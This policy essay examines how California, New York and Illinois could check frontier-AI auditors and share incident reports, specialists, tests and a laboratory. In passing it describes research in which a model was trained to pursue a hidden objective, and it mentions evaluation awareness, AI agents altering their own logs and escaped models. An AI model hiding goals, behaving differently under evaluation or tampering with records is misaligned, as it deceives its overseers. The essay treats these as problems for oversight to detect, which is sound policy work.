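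Leniency is harder to detect in an AI audit than in a pollution audit. A second engineer can remeasure a smokestack's emissions, compare them with the legal limit, and show that the first engineer was wrong, but two competent testers may honestly disagree about whether a model could help someone build a weapon. However, an AI evaluator with a public reputation has more to lose from a false report than an obscure auditing firm in Gujarat, especially if a serious incident follows.

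Credit ratings suggest that reputation isn't enough to keep private auditors rigorous. The companies that issued mortgage securities paid some of the best-known agencies in finance to rate them, and those agencies gave top ratings to huge numbers of securities that collapsed in the crisis of 2007 and 2008. In 2010 the US Senate voted to have a public board assign the agencies, but Congress ultimately required only a study, and issuers still generally choose who rates them. California's idea of assigning verifiers could also go unimplemented if legislators leave it as something to "consider".

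Auditors can face pressure even when developers don't pay them. METR doesn't charge for its reviews, but METR staff member Rif Saurous told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories, Lost Coast Outpost reports. A legal right of access, like the one Illinois has given its auditors, would remove that pressure, but a central fund wouldn't.

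The Illinois legislature could add the cost of audits to the fee it charges large developers and let IEMA-OHS assign the auditors. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a similar body to accredit and fund evaluators, because outside assessments currently rely on vendors that the companies select. With only ten developers and perhaps five suitable auditors, assigning auditors at random would often create a conflict of interest. Officials would first have to exclude auditors with ties to the company, which might sometimes leave none.

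### What skill does a state need to check the auditors?

Part of overseeing auditors is clerical work, such as confirming that an auditor has disclosed its customers, named its staff and kept its records. The version of AB 1405 that the California Senate Committee on Appropriations analyzed would also have barred auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it, which is easy to check. Running the auditor registry would still cost $5 million to $10 million a year, GovOps estimated in 2025. That is about as much as the illustrative 20-person technical office in New York, although the registry would cover auditors of every kind of AI.

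Judging an auditor's methods is level 2 work. Someone at GovOps will have to read an applicant's proposed tests and notice, for instance, if they fail to check for evaluation awareness. A professional certificate would make this easier, but the profession has not yet created one that is widely trusted.

A practical alternative is to test applicants. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes how researchers at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and challenged four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which could only use the model through its ordinary interface and couldn't see the training data, failed. A state could commission a few open-weight models with planted faults and see which applicants found them. It would need to replace the models regularly, since applicants would tell each other about the faults. The exercise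 also shows why officials should ask what access an auditor had before they trust a report that found no problems.

Certification happens once, but Gujarat's example suggests that the state must keep checking auditors afterward. The repeat measurements there covered only a random sample, which an auditor couldn't predict. An AI regulator could do the same by asking to see the evidence for a few of the audit's findings, rereading some of the transcripts, or rerunning part of a test on the same version of the model.

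Repeating part of a test is cheaper than testing from scratch. If a full test of a model's hacking ability costs $150,000 in computing, repeating a fifth of it costs about $30,000. Doing that once a year for ten developers would cost $300,000, less than the full cost of one specialist. The two specialists who read the state's incident reports could do this work on the developers' systems.

Auditors need oversight even in a mature profession like financial auditing. Since the Enron scandal, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board has inspected the firms that audit American public companies. In 46% of the audits it reviewed in 2023, it found that the firm hadn't gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The board picks many of those audits because they look risky, so the typical audit is probably better. Still, licensed accountants did these audits under detailed standards, which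 AI auditors don't have.

Aviation shows the danger of delegating without rechecking. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the certification of the 737 MAX on its behalf. The Transportation Department's inspector general later found that the agency hadn't fully understood Boeing's safety assessments of a new flight-control system until after the first of two crashes, which together killed 346 people. The agency had far more engineers than any state AI office will have, but they lacked the information they needed.

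No state yet has the legal power to recheck AI auditors' work properly. Illinois exempts an auditor's working papers from public disclosure if the state obtains them, but it doesn't give its agencies a right to see them. SB 813 lets GovOps suspend a verifier for keeping poor records but doesn't expressly let it inspect the verifier's files on a developer. The earlier version of AB 1405 would at least have allowed auditors to answer an official inquiry without breaching confidentiality. A clause giving the state the full report, the working papers and the right to repeat a sample of the tests would improve audits more than a longer list of qualifications would.

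The small number of auditors would make it hard for a state to use its power to suspend one. If California had five licensed auditors and suspended one, the other four would have to take on its clients, and some might have conflicts of interest. Officials might therefore hesitate to suspend a careless auditor. They could use milder penalties, such as publishing the faults they found or, if the state controls assignments, giving the auditor less work.

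## Can states pool their staff, reports and testing?

California, New York and Illinois will oversee the same few companies. If a developer loses control of a model and someone is hurt, the developer will have to tell all three states, and each will need specialists who can judge the report. The states could divide that work by sharing confidential reports, staff, test results and a laboratory. New York's law lets the state share reports, but California and Illinois have much less freedom to share theirs. None of the three acts provides for shared staff or a shared laboratory.

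### Narayan's plan for sharing reports

Most states have no frontier AI law, so they may not hear about an incident until it becomes public. CSIS lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts that resemble the three acts, but even a state that passed one would need time to find people who could enforce it. Narayan, a Georgetown law student and summer research fellow at LawAI, proposed in September 2026 that New York share its confidential reports with other states through a platform that financial regulators already use. Copying a report costs almost nothing, and the other states would get early warnings without each setting up its own reporting system.

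The Nationwide Multistate Licensing System (NMLS) best fits this description. According to its *2025 Annual Report*, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS) owns and runs NMLS on behalf of its members, the financial regulators of all 50 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. A mortgage lender or money transmitter files its documents in NMLS once and chooses the states where it wants a license. Each state then decides whether to grant one. DFS already takes cryptocurrency license applications through NMLS.

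CSBS also runs the State Examination System, in which examiners from several states can work on the same case and exchange documents with the company they are examining. This is closer to what states would need for sharing AI reports. DIGIT might receive a report through its own channel, remove details such as unfixed security flaws, and post the rest where only named officials could open it.

But the people on this network regulate finance, so DIGIT would have to get two emergency agencies, Cal OES and IEMA-OHS, admitted or go through those states' financial regulators. A federal law protects confidential records that regulators put in NMLS, but only when they are shared among officials who oversee mortgages or financial services. In a state with no frontier law, a bank examiner might receive a report about an escaped model and have nobody to pass it to.

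### Is new legislation really unnecessary?

New York can share its reports with other states without a new law. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* lets DIGIT transmit incident reports and summaries about internal use to "other governmental entities", a phrase broad enough to include other states. The section lists the need to coordinate with other agencies as a reason to share. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* adds that DIGIT may consider requirements on "sharing plans and protocols", but this is weaker support because the phrase appears in a list of things that developers might have to report or publish.

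The other two laws are narrower:

| | New York | California | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may receive incident reports? | "Other governmental entities" | Legislature, governor, federal government and "appropriate state agencies" | General Assembly, governor, federal government and "appropriate State agencies" |
| Does the clause cover summaries about internal use? | Yes | No | No |
| Must officials weigh the risks to secrets and security? | They may | They must "strongly consider" them | They must "strongly consider" them |
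| Does the act's secrecy clause clearly protect a report from another state? | No | No | Probably, if it is an incident report |
| Does a report to another state satisfy the law? | No | No | No |

"Appropriate state agencies" most naturally means a state's own agencies. The Illinois General Assembly text capitalizes "State", as Illinois statutes usually do when they mean Illinois. California has a better argument for sharing with other states, because its general records law lets an agency give exempt records to another government agency that agrees to keep them confidential. But a cautious lawyer at Cal OES could object that legislators wrote a specific list for AI incidents and left other states off it. Adding "agencies of other states" to both clauses would make clear that sharing is allowed.

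Keeping shared reports confidential is harder than getting permission to share them. New York exempts the reports it transmits from its own public-records law, but it can't control what Ohio's law makes public. Even California might not fully protect a report sent by DIGIT, because the text that Counsel Stack reproduces exempts incident reports submitted to Cal OES under California's own reporting section. DIGIT's report would then have to fit a general exemption, such as the one for trade secrets. DIGIT could reduce the risk by requiring a written confidentiality agreement and letting officials read a report on screen without downloading it. If a state's records law could still force officials to release what they had read, DIGIT should send that state only a warning.

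New York could start sharing without new legislation, as Narayan argues, but a network in which every state both gives and receives reports would probably need new laws.

### Can one report satisfy all three states?

A developer can't meet the other states' requirements by filing in New York, because all three acts accept only federal substitutes for their own requirements. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* suggests that the clauses allowing federal substitutes might make a court less likely to find that a future federal law implicitly displaced the state laws.

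If developers reported through a recognized federal system, two of the states could be left uninformed. Only New York would still be sure to receive copies of the reports, and it also has the most freedom to share them.

For now, filing three times is a small burden. The three forms require almost the same facts, so a company can write one statement and submit it for all three within 72 hours. Carnegie Endowment (2026) praised New York's act for harmonizing with California's. The Center for Data Innovation's *New York's AI Safety Law Claims National Alignment but Delivers Fragmentation* (2026) described "more friction, not more coherence". That paper was written in January, before New York's amendments brought the definitions closer together, so part of its criticism is out of date.

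But states with the same definitions can still reach different decisions. A Cal OES official concluded that the Hugging Face hack didn't meet California's threshold, and DIGIT could disagree about a similar case under nearly identical wording. A shared team should therefore establish what happened and leave each state to apply its own law.

Insurance regulators are working out how to avoid repeating one another's questions. Under a draft of the AI questionnaire they have been testing, a company can point to answers it has already given another state, and regulators may accept them if they are still current (NAIC). DIGIT and IEMA-OHS could do the same with follow-up questions after an incident. Answering those questions would take a developer far more time than the initial report.

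Those follow-up answers would also be more useful to share. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) points out that state laws don't specify what investigation must follow a report or what evidence developers must keep. Sending a "short and plain statement" to 50 states would tell more of them about an incident without helping any of them understand it much better.

### Have states begun to cooperate?

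So far, states have cooperated on frontier AI most clearly in drafting laws, with New York and Illinois borrowing heavily from California. When Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's act, the Daily Herald described it as part of a push for a "state-driven national framework". But the acts don't create a joint body to run such a framework.

State officials have formed groups on related subjects. In April 2025, California's privacy agency and seven attorneys general founded the Consortium of Privacy Regulators to share expertise and coordinate investigations. That November, the attorneys general of North Carolina and Utah announced an AI task force with OpenAI and Microsoft. The privacy consortium is a better model for overseeing developers, because officials can't discuss confidential evidence about OpenAI in a group that includes the company.

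Attorneys general have also long brought cases jointly. In 2023, 33 states sued Meta together over harm to young users. Offices in such cases usually sign an agreement to keep shared documents confidential, divide the work and split the cost of experts. California and Alabama, which both subpoenaed OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack, could work together this way without waiting for their legislatures, though each would have to check its own rules on investigative records.

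### How could states share specialists?

State financial regulators already examine some companies jointly. Since 2021, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS) has promoted "One Company, One Exam", in which examiners from several states do a single examination of a large national payments firm. Tony Vasile, a senior vice president at CSBS, told Dodd Frank Update that the organization had been building common standards across states to help them coordinate. AI specialists from different states would also need common standards, such as an agreed way to preserve a developer's logs.

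Emergency agencies can also borrow staff from other states through the Emergency Management Assistance Compact, which all 50 states have joined. A state can request staff after its governor declares an emergency, and it reimburses the state that sent them. Cal OES and IEMA-OHS handle these requests for California and Illinois, so both know the procedure. The compact covers technological hazards and could bring security engineers to a state during an AI disaster. It wouldn't help with an ordinary incident report, because a governor wouldn't declare an emergency over one.

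To share specialists for everyday work, the states would need a written agreement on pay, supervision and confidentiality. California and Illinois limit summaries about internal use to people who need to know, which might exclude someone on another state's payroll. Each state could avoid the problem by appointing the shared specialists to its own part-time posts.

### An illustration: three teams of six or one team of 18

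Suppose California, New York and Illinois could each afford six specialists at $350,000 a year, including overheads. They could hire separately or put all 18 in one team. The numbers in this table are illustrative:

| | Three separate teams | One shared team |
|---|---|---|
| Total yearly cost | $6.3 million | $6.3 million |
| Security engineers | 2 in each state | 5 |
| Machine-learning researchers | 2 in each state | 6 |
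| Biological and chemical weapons experts | 1 in each state | 3 |
| Engineers who build and secure test systems | 1 in each state | 2 |
| Specialists in tampered logs and in statistics | None | 2 |
| How often a security engineer is on call | Every other week | One week in five |
| Staff left after keeping one person on duty at all times | 1 in each state | 13 |

The last row is based on the number of hours in a year. Keeping one person on duty day and night takes 8,760 hours a year, and a full-time employee works about 1,800, so the job needs roughly five people. A team of six could do this only by giving up nearly all its other work. With so few developers to watch, paying someone to work every night would probably be a waste anyway. An on-call schedule is cheaper, and engineers are much more likely to stay in a job that interrupts one weekend in five than every other weekend.

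The shared team costs as much in salaries as three separate teams, but it can do more work. After an incident like the Hugging Face attack, three separate teams would read many of the same logs and ask the company many of the same questions. The shared team could assign six people to the incident and keep 12 on other work. It could also employ someone who only looks for signs that an AI agent has altered its records, while a team of six could hardly devote a position to that. If a security engineer resigned, the shared team would lose a fifth of its security engineers, whereas a separate team would lose half.

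Each state would lose control over priorities. California might want help with its lawsuit against OpenAI in the same month that New York needed its annual report written. Two states could outvote the third on whom to hire or which model to test. A governor who thought the team had been too lenient with a company couldn't act alone to replace its director. That protects the staff from political pressure but makes it harder for voters to hold anyone responsible.

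As a compromise, for the same cost, each state could keep one security engineer and one machine-learning researcher, and the other 12 specialists could form the shared team. The shared team would handle tests, large investigations and work that needs rarer specialties. Every state office would still have people who could read a report on the day it arrived and challenge the shared team's conclusions.

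### What would shared tests and a laboratory save?

Sharing test results saves the most money on computing. If three states all ran the same 20 tests a year, at $150,000 per test, they would spend $9 million in total, or $3 million each. Dividing the tests among them would reduce the cost to $1 million each. They should still repeat a sample of one another's tests, because otherwise one state's mistake would mislead all three.

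The three acts don't stop states from exchanging results on models that anyone can buy. But their secrecy clauses mainly protect what developers and their employees submit, not what a state's own testers write. A test report that explained how to get weapons instructions from a model would have to be kept secret under a general exemption for security information, and those exemptions differ from state to state. For unreleased models, the developer's terms might also forbid sharing results. States should negotiate those terms together, so that permission for one state to test covers all three.

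A joint laboratory would improve security more than it would cut hardware costs. Three states that shared one eight-chip server instead of each renting their own would together save only about $420,000 a year. But they would need only one isolated network and one set of background checks, and a developer would probably trust one well-protected site more readily than three. New York's Binghamton center could do some of this work for other states if they paid for its scientists' time. The laboratory would have no more right to a company's secret models than the states that owned it.

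### Who would pay, and who might take advantage?

California has no fee like those in New York and Illinois, so its Legislature would have to appropriate the money each year. Split equally, the 18-person team would cost each state $2.1 million. If the states paid in proportion to population instead, California would owe more than half and Illinois less than a fifth.

Developers could object to paying for another state's work, because the fee in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* covers only New York's own act. To address this, the team could record its hours, as law firms do, and bill each state for its own cases. If all three states had received the same report, they would split the bill. Illinois could make up some shortfalls later, since its fee can also recover a deficit from earlier years.

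Other states might read the shared reports and contribute nothing, but sharing with one more state adds almost no expense and may help it warn a hospital or power company in time. The main drawback is that each extra reader increases the risk of a leak. DIGIT could send brief warnings to every state and keep full reports for those that sign a confidentiality agreement and contribute money or a specialist.

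A shared system also means that one stolen password could expose every state's files, and one bad judgment could mislead three attorneys general at once. States could limit the damage from a theft by keeping the original reports themselves and giving the shared team access only to the cases it is working on. The specialists who stay in each state would be the main protection against bad judgment.

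Dependence on outside funding is another weakness. For about two decades, the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center has helped state and local governments deal with cyberattacks, including through a 24-hour security center. Its federal funding ended in September 2025, and it began charging members for its services. An AI team that relied on a federal grant could also lose it, perhaps soon after criticizing a company the White House favored.

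### Would the states need permission from Congress?

The Constitution forbids a state from making "any Agreement or Compact with another State" without the consent of Congress. The Supreme Court has long held that states need that consent only when an agreement would increase their power at the expense of the federal government.

The most useful precedent is the Multistate Tax Commission, whose staff audit large companies for several states at once. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an argument by US Steel and other companies that the commission was unconstitutional because Congress had never approved it. The Court reasoned that the commission had no power its members couldn't have used separately, that each state could reject its rules, and that any state could leave. A shared AI team that investigated incidents and advised member states would fit that description well.

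A joint body that could order a company to halt a model would be riskier. Each state would first need that power itself, and the Justice Department could argue that the states were jointly setting national policy. State constitutions can also be an obstacle. In 2020, Colorado's Supreme Court held that a standard from the Insurance Compact, which Congress hadn't approved, couldn't override a Colorado statute.

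Congress's consent would turn a compact into federal law, which is a large advantage. But Congress is considering bills to displace the states' AI laws, so it is unlikely to approve a compact that strengthens them. The states would do better to begin with a nonbinding memorandum on sharing confidential reports and lending staff, which DIGIT could propose as soon as its law takes effect on January 1.
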